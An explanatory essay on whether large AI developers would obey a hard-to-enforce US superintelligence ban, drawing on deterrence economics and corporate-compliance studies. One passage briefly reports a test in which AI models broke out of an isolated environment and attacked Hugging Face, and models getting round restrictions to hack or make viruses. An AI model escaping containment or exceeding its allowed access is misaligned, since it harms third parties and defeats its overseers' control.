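# Whether large AI firms would obey a superintelligence ban that is hard to enforce

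## A superintelligence ban and what makes it hard to enforce

A superintelligence ban is a law that forbids building superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed such laws in 2026. These laws would most affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

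A ban would be difficult to enforce against large AI companies because training takes place on computers in closed buildings, forbidden training looks much like permitted training, and officials who learn of a breach may prefer not to act. But big companies also face pressure from people other than regulators. Employees can disclose a breach, investors can sell their shares, insurers can withdraw cover, and directors can end up in court. The question is whether these pressures would keep a frontier developer within a national law when the state can seldom check compliance. Whether governments would obey a treaty is a separate question.

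### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A British bill seeks the same prohibition, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

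The ban covers any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' wording of 23 September, which defines superintelligence as "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or any AI with the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A machine about as good as a person at a great many things would have been illegal under that wording, but under the 23 September wording it would probably be legal unless it could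 destroy or disempower humanity.

The bill would prohibit much more than building superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing it, and a Hong Kong report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds owning and funding. If funding counts, an investor who knowingly pays for the work would also break the law. The bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions.

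In addition to the permanent ban, the sponsors propose a temporary pause on "advanced AI", which they define by a measurable quantity: at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. The head of a new federal department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, as The Standard describes it, no company could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that it had not yet released. The threshold is low for large AI firms. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a cluster of 100,000 such chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reaches 10²⁵ in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

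Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, alter it or disable it. If superintelligence came into existence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

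The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company and cancels its charter. The government could also take the intellectual property and other assets involved. Decision-makers who recklessly violate the law would risk fines and up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that employees who take part without making the decisions would be barred from the industry for ten years.

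None of this is law, and both versions were still in committee in early November 2026. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The bill's chances have improved, but two obstacles remain. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it first. President Trump, who opposes such restrictions, could also veto it, and overriding a veto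 takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Hidden work, disputed work and unpunished breaches

People who call a superintelligence ban unenforceable can have quite different problems in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Companies may hide work that violates the ban. The ban covers development, so a developer that trains a system past the legal limit breaks the law even if it never releases the system. An outside observer would see only a data centre drawing power, as it does during lawful work. Some of the conduct that most worries the sponsors happens out of public view. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A company can run that process entirely on its own machines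 and show the public only the resulting chatbot, or nothing.

In other cases the work is visible, but it is unclear whether the ban covers it. Published accounts of the bill already differ on what it would cover, before any court has considered it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, and that the sponsors' own account shows this. Tom's Guide tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

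Reason has a point about the precursor characteristics. Sanders and Casar wrote in their press release that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Sanders's office also cited a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unauthorised cyberattacks are on HK01's list of forbidden characteristics, but a prosecutor and the company's lawyers could agree on the facts and still dispute whether a model "shows" that characteristic if it attacked somebody once, because of faults in a test. The definition of superintelligence itself is even harder to apply, because "exceeds human performance across most domains" requires a measurement, and someone has to choose the domains, the tests and the humans. A company could cross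 the line without knowing it because it hadn't run the relevant test.

Even a public and obvious breach could go unpunished. The president would appoint the head of the new department, and President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was probably promising to encourage AI in general, since he had just decreed that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents, and Common Dreams observes that he seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning. But his general position is clear enough from Executive Order 14409, which, as The Standard notes, rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. If a company announced a superintelligence under such an administration, the officials with the power to dissolve it might well congratulate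 it. The severity of the penalty also makes enforcement less certain, since a government that would readily fine a firm may hesitate to dissolve one on which much of the economy relies.

Proposals for treaties with verification concentrate on inspectors and monitoring equipment. These help detect hidden work, but they do little to fix a vague definition of what is banned and nothing to make a government act if it prefers not to.

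### The argument that outside pressure would be enough

The case for expecting obedience anyway rests on four premises.

1. A frontier developer depends on many insiders and outside parties, among them employees, directors, investors, lenders, insurers, cloud providers and auditors.
2. Some of them would learn of a breach, or would punish it once they knew.
3. The people who run the company foresee this when they decide what to build.
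4. The cost that they foresee exceeds the gain that they expect.

If all four premises hold, the company obeys, and it matters much less that the regulator can see only part of what the company does. The first premise is little more than a description of a modern corporation. The second is weaker than it looks because of the word "or". An investor who would sell on news of a breach may never hear of it, and an engineer who knows everything may have no way to punish the company. So the argument needs people who would find out, people who would punish the company, and some way for the information to get from the first group to the second. The third premise is a psychological claim that fails if executives are careless or have persuaded themselves that their project is legal. The fourth compares two quantities that nobody has measured.

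A company might also obey because its directors think the ban is right, or because it routinely obeys laws. Neither reason depends on the four premises. Refuting the premises would therefore show that fear of outsiders would not stop the developers from cheating, but not that they would cheat.

The opposing argument starts from the same facts about dependence.

1. The parties on whom a developer depends also depend on it. Employees hold its shares, cloud providers earn money from it, and investors own it.
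2. Only a few people need to know the whole of a forbidden project, and they can describe it to everyone else as something lawful.
3. The people who run the company expect a rival to break the ban if they do not, or expect that whoever builds superintelligence first will be beyond punishment.
4. The gain has no obvious ceiling, whereas a company cannot lose more than it has.

This is a serious argument. Its third premise describes a view held at the top of the American government. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. A chief executive who believed that would expect only the companies that lost the race to risk the corporate death penalty. The fourth premise is sound for the company itself, but prison terms can punish individuals beyond the limit of the company's assets.

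The first premise is more doubtful, since some employees already support the ban against their employers' commercial interest. The Los Angeles Times names two of the bill's supporters: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who made clear that he was not speaking for the company. A handful of signatures is little evidence of what the thousands who did not sign think. A single person who knows about a secret project could still expose it, but a company that intends to break the law will choose carefully whom it tells.

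### Detecting and penalising pressures

The weak "or" in the second premise is a reason to sort the pressures by what they do. A detecting pressure can expose a hidden breach. It comes from employees, auditors and cloud providers, who are close enough to the work to notice one. A penalising pressure makes the consequences of a breach worse once people know of it. Investors sell, lenders call in loans, insurers refuse to pay, and courts hold directors personally liable. Some parties can do both. For example, a cloud provider might notice an odd pattern of use and then cut the customer off.

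Deterrence depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so even a ruinous penalty deters nobody if violations can't be detected, and certain detection doesn't deter anyone if no penalty follows. Adding a fifth party that can penalise firms to four others therefore achieves little if no party can detect violations.

Which pressure matters most depends on why the ban is hard to enforce. If a firm hides the work, every pressure depends on someone detecting it. If the breach is known but the government chooses not to act, only private penalties remain. These don't need the president's consent. An insurer, for example, can cancel a policy whatever the Department of Artificial Intelligence's position. Pressure is harder to apply when people dispute whether the ban covers the work. An employee can report what a system does but can't settle whether it is a superintelligence,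 and an investor has little reason to leave a company whose lawyers have a respectable case that it has done nothing wrong.

### How the developers differ

The five main developers depend on different parties. Two are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At the start of 2026, the five compared as follows.

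| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the votes | Publicly traded | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | No | Mostly those of others, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board | No | Mostly those of others, chiefly Amazon and Google |
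| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes | Yes, through Alphabet | Its own |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | Yes | Mostly its own |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk | No | Mostly its own, around Memphis |

SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026. The column on public trading is the most likely to become outdated, since a stock-exchange listing would change the entry for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

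A cloud provider could stop much of the work at OpenAI or Anthropic by refusing to serve a company that broke the law. Google is its own cloud provider, so it would have to cut off its own work. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta can sell, and a falling share price hurts, but they cannot outvote the founders. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to bodies with a public mission. That might make their boards stricter about a ban, or it might persuade them that it would be better for their own company to build superintelligence carefully than for a rival to build it. The first premise therefore holds for all five companies. The people it refers to differ somewhat from company to company, but all five need their employees.

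## Comparing the gain from a breach with the expected penalty

Economists usually compare the gain from a breach with the expected penalty using a method that Gary Becker published in 1968. It assumes that a would-be offender weighs the likely benefit of a crime against the likely punishment. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of research on pollution law, describes how the method applies to firms. In this account, a firm treats a fine as a cost of doing business and obeys a rule only if obeying costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by the resulting loss.

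### The break-even probability

Let G be what a firm gains by breaking the law instead of obeying it, p the probability of punishment, and F everything that the firm loses if punishment comes. The firm breaks the law if

G > p × F.

Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even probability:

p* = G / F.

A firm that cares only about money obeys when the chance of punishment is above p* and breaks the law when it is below.

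Suppose that a frontier developer worth $1,000 billion is considering a secret project to build superintelligence. Its executives think the project has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that success would be worth $500 billion more than anything they could do lawfully. G is therefore $50 billion. If the penalty is dissolution, F is $1,000 billion and the break-even probability is 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ban's sponsors might want such a drastic penalty. It could deter this firm even if 95% of breaches went unpunished. A $10 billion fine would not deter the firm even if punishment were certain, because p* would be 500%.

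The probability p combines the chances that a breach is discovered, that the government then prosecutes, and that a court agrees the ban covers the work. Suppose these chances are 40%, 50% and 50%. Then p is 10% and the expected penalty is $100 billion, twice the gain, so the firm obeys. If a president who dislikes the ban takes office and the chance of prosecution falls to 10%, the expected penalty drops to $20 billion and breaching the ban becomes profitable, even though inspectors can see as much as before.

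Delay also weakens the penalty. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) studied DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for decades, and concluded that polluting was rational for the company under reasonable probabilities of detection. *Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson, 2023) reports that the break-even probability in that study was 19%. A later version of the 2017 paper puts most of the blame on the long gap between the decision to pollute and the bill for it. If the developer in the example discounts future losses by 10% a year, a dissolution ten years away counts as a loss of only $386 billion today, and p* rises from 5% to 13%.

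The gain from a breach, G, differs between firms, so the same penalty will deter some and not others. Partial compliance is still useful under a pollution rule, because the air gets cleaner if four factories in five comply, but a superintelligence ban fails if even one developer in five builds a superintelligence. The average developer's calculation therefore matters less than the calculation of the developer with the most to gain, or of the one that thinks it is least likely to be punished.

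### Prizes larger than any penalty

A company can't lose more than it has, so even if the penalty is dissolution, F can't exceed the value of the firm. Heyes traces this point to a 1986 article by Steven Shavell on "judgment-proof" offenders, who ignore the part of a penalty that they can't pay. In the example, the break-even probability reaches 100% when G is $1,000 billion, and above that the breach would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

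That result assumes that the owners keep the gain after the company is dissolved, for instance because they have already sold shares or taken dividends. But the American bill provides for confiscation as well as dissolution. If the government recovers the whole gain, F becomes $1,000 billion plus G, and p* stays below 100% but still rises with G. Deterring a breach that would gain $1,000 billion takes a 50% chance of punishment, and deterring one that would gain $9,000 billion takes 90%. Confiscation makes deterrence easier, but for a very large gain the state would still have to catch and punish nearly every offender.

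Companies can also lower the cap on their penalties by putting risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Heyes cites a 1992 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found evidence that large American corporations did this with their most environmentally risky activities. A developer could do the same with a forbidden project by setting up a small company that rents its computers and owns almost nothing. The threat of dissolving a subsidiary worth $5 billion would not deter a parent that hoped to gain $50 billion, so the ban's penalties would have to apply to the parent.

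Superintelligence adds a difficulty that pollution doesn't have, because an owner who succeeds might be too powerful to punish. In that case the firm risks the penalty only if the project fails. Let s be the chance of success, still worth $500 billion. The firm breaks the law if

s × 500 > (1 − s) × p × 1,000.

With a one-in-ten chance of success, the break-even probability is 5.6%, only slightly more than before. At one in two it is 50%, compared with 25% without the immunity, and at two in three it is 100%, compared with 33%. So the hope of escaping punishment makes little difference to a firm that thinks the project is unlikely to succeed, but it can cancel the penalty's deterrent effect on one that is confident of success. Catching the project before it finishes solves this problem, so early detection is more useful than a harsher sentence.

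If the system caused a catastrophe instead, there might be nobody left to punish or to impose a penalty. An executive who thought this likely would have a strong reason to stop even without a law, since he would be among the victims. The law matters for executives who think a catastrophe unlikely, but no later penalty could make their companies bear the full harm to everyone else. A ban therefore has to punish the attempt to build the system, as the American bill would by outlawing development.

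Very severe penalties can also lead firms to commit worse violations or hide accidental ones. Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how fast the penalty grows with the severity of the violation. A company that already faces dissolution for training a model that barely violates the ban has no more to lose, as a company, by building a much more dangerous one. Heyes also notes that if penalties for oil spills are too heavy, tanker captains may hide spills they would otherwise have reported in time for a clean-up. A developer that discovered its newest model had accidentally violated the ban would have a similar reason to hide it. Prosecutors could reduce these problems by seeking dissolution only for the worst breaches, but that would make the threat less certain.

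### What secrecy does to the gain

A company can't openly sell a system it has to hide, or use it to raise money from investors. Suppose sales would have made up four-fifths of the $50 billion gain in the example. Secrecy then cuts G to $10 billion and the break-even probability from 5% to 1%. This favours obedience, because a smaller chance of being penalised is enough to make a breach unprofitable.

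A company could still earn a lot indirectly from a hidden system. It could use the system to design chips, write software, cut the cost of training its lawful models or trade in financial markets, and sell the results as its ordinary work. The most valuable use might be AI research, since each system could help build a better one. If such uses recovered half of the lost sales, G would be $30 billion and p* would be 3%. A company might also accept delayed revenue if it expected a decisive lead over its rivals or a repeal of the ban.

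The more a company uses the system, the more it gains, but the harder the system is to hide. Rivals and regulators would wonder how a lawful research team had suddenly made ten years of progress, and more employees would have to know or guess about it. The need for secrecy should therefore deter a company that wants a product more than one that wants power or a head start.

Firms can also spend money to lower p. Heyes describes his 1993 model, in which factories invest in being hard to inspect. A factory might set up clean areas solely to occupy inspectors, or buy the surrounding land so that monitoring equipment outside the fence is further from the chimney. In this model, more frequent inspections or stiffer penalties can increase pollution because they make hiding more worthwhile. Heyes concludes that regulators should inspect less often and more thoroughly. An AI developer might similarly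 split a training run across several sites or mix it with permitted jobs. Monthly inspections would do little to detect either if inspectors saw only what the company chose to show them.

The law can shrink G as well. In a 1994 model that Heyes summarises, Nowell and Shogren looked at firms that dump waste illegally and fight the fines in court. Raising the fine could lead firms to spend more on lawyers and dump more. Making legal dumping cheaper reliably reduced illegal dumping. By the same logic, a ban is easier to obey if it leaves developers plenty of profitable work. The proposed pause on "advanced AI" would instead stop most of their lawful model training while it lasted, so a company that obeyed would give up far more than superintelligence, and G would be larger.

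### Why firms comply more than the formula predicts

Becker's formula predicts widespread cheating wherever inspections are rare and fines are small, but many firms appear to comply. Heyes and a colleague named this the Harrington paradox, after a 1988 article by the economist Winston Harrington. One of Harrington's examples was Connecticut, which issued notices for about 800 pollution violations in an average year and imposed penalties for only 21 of them. The average penalty was $221, or less than $6 when spread across all the violations the state knew about.

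Some of the compliance may not be real, since regulators tend to count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early study, by a White House council, found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits, but only 11% of the time. Becker's formula doesn't easily explain why a factory would break the rules now and then but obey them for the rest of the year. Such a factory is also a poor model for a superintelligence ban, because even one breach of the ban may be too many.

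Harrington explains this with a model in which a regulator who can't impose large fines can still treat firms differently according to their record.

1. The regulator divides firms into a trusted group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a suspect group, which it inspects often and fines heavily.
2. When an inspector catches a trusted firm breaking the rule, the regulator moves it to the suspect group.
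3. When an inspector finds a suspect firm obeying, the regulator may return it to the trusted group.
4. Each firm chooses the policy that costs it least over the long run, counting future costs for somewhat less than present ones.

Firms always comply if compliance costs them very little, and never comply if it costs them a great deal. Firms in between break the ban while they are trusted and obey it while they are under suspicion.

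Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006). In one version, complying costs a firm 200 per round. A trusted firm faces a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, so its average fine for cheating is 10. A suspect firm faces a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so its average fine is 150. Both figures are below 200, so under Becker's formula the firm should cheat in either group.

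But a suspect firm can leave the suspect group by obeying. If passing an inspection brings a 90% chance of release, the firm has a 45% chance each round of returning to the group where cheating costs little. If each round's costs count for 90% as much as the previous round's, a suspect firm that always cheats expects total costs of 1,500. One that obeys while suspect, then cheats after release until an inspector catches it, expects about 877. So the suspect firm obeys, although the fine alone would not make it. Economists call this extra incentive leverage. It disappears if passing brings only a 10% chance of release, because obeying then costs about 1,737 and the firm is better off cheating.

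Cason and Gangadharan put 114 undergraduates at Purdue University in the position of such firms. Each made 61 choices between complying and violating, for real money, and the median student earned $12.75. The students faced seven combinations of compliance cost and chance of release. Their choices in the suspect group show how well the model predicted compliance.

| Chance of release after passing inspection | Cost of complying | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
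|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 200 | 100% | 49% |
| 10% | 375 | 100% | 81% |
| 90% | 7 | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 100 | 0% | 18% |
| 90% | 200 | 0% | 37% |
| 90% | 375 | 100% | 64% |

The students responded to leverage, but much less sharply than the model predicts. With a compliance cost of 200, a better chance of release should have cut violations from 100% to zero, but it cut them only from 49% to 37%. In the trusted group, where the model predicts constant cheating in all but the lowest-cost case, students cheated between 73% and 93% of the time.

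Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by supposing that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. In their version, a person picks strategy i, which has an expected payoff of Uᵢ, with probability

qᵢ = exp(Uᵢ/μ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/μ),

where μ measures how noisy the choices are. When μ is close to zero people nearly always choose the best strategy, and when it is very large they choose at random. A single value of μ reproduced every observed violation rate to within 14%. The students also became less noisy with practice. Fear of risk explained nothing: its estimated effect was zero.

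A frontier developer has lawyers and far more at stake than a student with $12.75, so it should make fewer mistakes about its own interests. But nobody knows G or p for a superintelligence project with any precision. If the expected penalty is only just above the gain, some developers will probably misjudge it and cheat, so a ban needs an expected penalty that exceeds the gain by a wide margin.

Leverage would be of limited use against superintelligence. It works because a firm expects to deal with the regulator again and wants better treatment when it does. A dissolved company will have no further dealings with the regulator, and the owner of a superintelligence may not need its goodwill. Harrington's mid-cost firms also cheat whenever they are trusted, which is 69% of the time in the version above. Leverage is better suited to the routine parts of the bill, such as the charters and the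 approval of development plans. If a company hid a minor breach, the proposed department could inspect it constantly and let it earn back lighter oversight by complying.

Heyes and Rickman showed in a 1999 model, described in Heyes's survey, that a regulator can get a similar effect by dealing with a firm on several matters at once. If complying with each of two rules costs a firm 15 and the maximum fine for each is 10, the firm will break both, even if punishment is certain. If the regulator offers to overlook one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, since it pays 15 instead of 20. Large AI companies have a lot of other business with the government, including contracts and merger reviews, so a determined administration would have more to bargain with than the ban's own penalties. It could also overlook work on superintelligence in return for something it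 wanted more.

Heyes mentions simpler explanations for the paradox too, among them that some firms are honest.

### Whether misconduct pays after the fines

The best evidence on whether penalties exceed gains in practice comes from Atkinson's study of the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. For every civil case that the federal government had brought against fixed sources such as power plants and refineries, he estimated what the company saved by breaking the law, using the same method as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 36% of cases, including almost every large violation, the company saved more than it paid in fines. The EPA would have had to raise its penalties about fivefold to remove the profit.

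One of the cases concerned ASARCO, a mining company whose copper smelter in Arizona had been in violation since 2005. In a 2015 settlement, ASARCO agreed to spend about $150 million on bringing the smelter into compliance, pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on local projects. It did not fully comply until 2019. Atkinson estimates that the company made about $32.5 million by putting off the expense for fourteen years.

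The government had caught all of these companies, so p was effectively 100%, yet the violation was often still profitable because F was too small. In every profitable case, the EPA had the authority to impose a larger penalty and its own policy called for one. Atkinson adds that companies suffer no meaningful loss of reputation after environmental violations, so nothing else made up for the low penalties. His estimates concern delayed spending on equipment, which is very different from building superintelligence, but they suggest that F should not be set to the maximum penalty in a statute.

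*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025, revised May 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how a company adapts when penalties are too low. In the model, a manager divides the company's resources between a useful activity and a harmful one, and shareholders choose what share of the profits to pay the manager. The paper has no data of its own on how often misconduct is profitable and cites Atkinson's study for that.

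In one numerical example, the manager puts 36% of resources into the harmful activity when there is no fine. A modest fine on the company's profits from that activity lowers this to 26%. But the fine also reduces the manager's reward for working hard, so the shareholders raise his share of the profits from 0.40% to 0.42%, and the harmful activity rises to 30%. Shareholders can encourage violations by paying the manager for profit, without ordering anyone to break the law. Companies can also weaken the effect of fines on managers by covering the cost.

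Admati and colleagues show that a stricter limit can increase harm when the penalty for exceeding it is a fixed fine. A company will stay just under a generous limit because doing so costs it little. If the regulator lowers the limit until complying costs more than the fine, the company will pay the fine and stop restricting the harm it does. The American bill would have an official adjust the computing threshold for advanced AI every year, and lowering it could have the same effect if the usual punishment for exceeding it turned out to be a fine.

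Discounts for cooperation can also increase harm. In one of their examples, a company can accept monitoring that raises the chance of detection in each period from 40% to 60%, in return for 40% off the fine. The company accepts and the authorities catch it sooner, but the smaller fine leads it to do almost three times as much of the harmful activity in the meantime. Total harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the law required the monitoring and gave no discount, harm would fall to 5.1. The result is not general, because with a lower starting fine the discount reduces harm slightly, but it is a reason to prefer compulsory monitoring of AI developers to rewards for volunteering.

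The paper also argues that penalties stay low because officials worry about harming innocent employees and customers, and because politicians protect companies they consider important. Boeing, for example, made false statements about the safety of its 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people, but less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion announced in its 2021 settlement was a criminal penalty. The Department of Justice later decided that Boeing had broken the settlement's terms, and Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty to a felony, but in 2025 the department made a new agreement that required no guilty plea. A frontier developer that thought itself equally important to the country would also expect to negotiate. If it expected to settle for $10 billion, a project worth $50 billion would look profitable even if the developer were sure to be caught and the statute allowed dissolution.

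## Why large firms often obey rules that are rarely checked

The Harrington paradox suggests that firms have reasons to obey besides the expected penalty. Legal scholars and criminologists have looked for these reasons, often by asking managers. If frontier developers have the same reasons, they might obey a superintelligence ban even when breaking it would be profitable.

### Four motives for obeying

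The motives that researchers distinguish fall into four groups. In principle, an observer could tell them apart by watching how a firm responds when its circumstances change.

| Motive | Why the firm obeys | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | It expects the state to catch and penalise a breach | It obeys less when inspections or penalties decrease |
| Social licence | It needs the acceptance of neighbours, customers and politicians | It behaves better where the public is watching, and does more than the law requires if the public expects more |
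| Felt duty | Its managers believe they ought to obey | It obeys even when a breach would be profitable and certain to stay secret |
| Internal routines | Its staff, equipment and procedures produce obedience unless someone intervenes | It goes on obeying after the original reason has gone, and most of its breaches are accidents |

In practice the motives overlap. A chemical company that fears headlines about a fine is worried about both punishment and its social licence. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) found that large chemical companies expected investors, customers and local governments to judge them by whether they obeyed the law, so even a trivial fine could do them real damage.

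Duty can mean agreeing with a particular rule or respecting the law in general. A factory manager who thinks pollution is wrong has both reasons to obey a pollution limit. An AI executive who believes that superintelligence would cure diseases, and that his company would build it safely, would obey a ban only out of respect for the law.

A firm may fear punishment because inspectors have punished it before, or because it has heard of other firms being punished, which is general deterrence. Gunningham and his co-authors add "implicit general deterrence", the assumption that breaking the law leads to punishment sooner or later. This assumption comes from a long history of enforcement and doesn't require knowledge of any particular case. A companion study, *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005), compares it to the way a driver in an unfamiliar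 city responds to a speed limit sign.

### What managers say about their motives

For the 2004 study, the researchers telephoned managers at 34 companies in Washington State and Ohio. Half were electroplaters, which coat metal parts with other metals and produce toxic waste. The largest of these had 117 employees. The other half were chemical companies with 20 to 67,000 employees. The interviewers first asked what environmental improvements each company had made and why. They brought up punishment only later, to avoid suggesting it as the reason.

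Ninety percent of the electroplaters said that the threat of fines and prison was a powerful motive in their industry, and 60% thought that a company had to comply or close. But few seemed to have worked out their chances of being caught. When they explained a particular improvement, 24% mentioned a penalty at their own company and 12% mentioned one at another company. More often, they said only that the law required it.

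Large chemical companies, those with more than 1,000 employees, gave different reasons. Only one said fines or prison sentences affected its behaviour. They worried more about bad publicity, because angry neighbours could hold up a permit or block an expansion, and customers could go elsewhere. The manager of a plant three blocks from city hall said he would do whatever it took to avoid complaints. Many said they went well beyond what the law required. Across both industries, almost half of the companies said they complied because it was the right thing to do.

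The companion study tested whether punishing one firm frightens others. Thornton and her colleagues chose eight serious penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000. One was against a vice-president of a Denver electroplating company who had let metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years. The researchers then surveyed 233 firms in the same industries and regions as the offenders. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% remembered a fine against some other company. At some time, 63% had acted because they heard about penalties elsewhere. Most often they had reviewed their procedures, but 32% of firms had installed new equipment.

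Fear does not seem to explain these actions. The survey found little sign that managers who knew of more penalties saw a greater risk, or that managers who saw a greater risk were more likely to act. Managers were also poorly informed about penalties. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed about ten times too low. Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a punishment mainly reminds firms to check their own compliance and reassures them that rivals who cheat get caught.

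That conclusion is plausible, but the survey is a weak test of it. It asked how risky a violation was at the time of the survey and whether the firm had ever acted. A company that a prosecution had frightened into compliance ten years earlier might feel quite safe by then. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they asked about the risk to an imaginary violator, which a law-abiding manager might rate very differently from the risk to his own firm.

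### Whether to believe them

Managers have an obvious reason to say they obey out of principle, and in the interviews some seemed to misjudge their own motives. Several credited their company's values with improvements the law had required. Others began by praising Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, but rarely mentioned it when asked why they had made a specific change.

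Honest companies might also have been more willing to take part. Depending on the group, 36% to 56% of eligible companies agreed to an interview. However, EPA records for the Washington electroplaters show no sign of this bias. Those that took part had been out of compliance for an average of 1.38 quarters in 2002–03, compared with 1.25 for those that declined.

A bigger problem with applying this research to a hard-to-enforce ban is that officials were checking these firms. The sewer district, the fire department or an environmental agency inspected every electroplater in the study at least once a year. So a manager who said he couldn't get away with dumping waste may have been right.

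The study's closest evidence on unchecked rules comes from a hypothetical question about what would happen if enforcement stopped. Most managers said they would keep running the equipment they had, but some doubted they would pay for anything new. One electroplater said he would look at what other companies were doing before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000. Most electroplaters also expected some other firms to stop complying. Managers would probably promise to carry on whether or not it was true, so the admissions about new spending are more informative.

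Pollution measurements give a better idea of what changed firms' behaviour. *Building Better Compliance* (Coglianese, 2022) describes an international study by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton that collected such data. The largest reductions, of 80% to 90% in some discharges, followed regulation rather than social pressure. Coglianese adds that the measurable effects of social pressure are often modest. Even so, many regulated firms break the rules. When the EPA inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities for each of three important rules, it found about 35% to just over 60% in breach, depending on the rule.

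### Which measures deter corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate deterrence to compare laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on offending by both companies and individuals. The most promising policies combined regular inspections with some cooperation or education.

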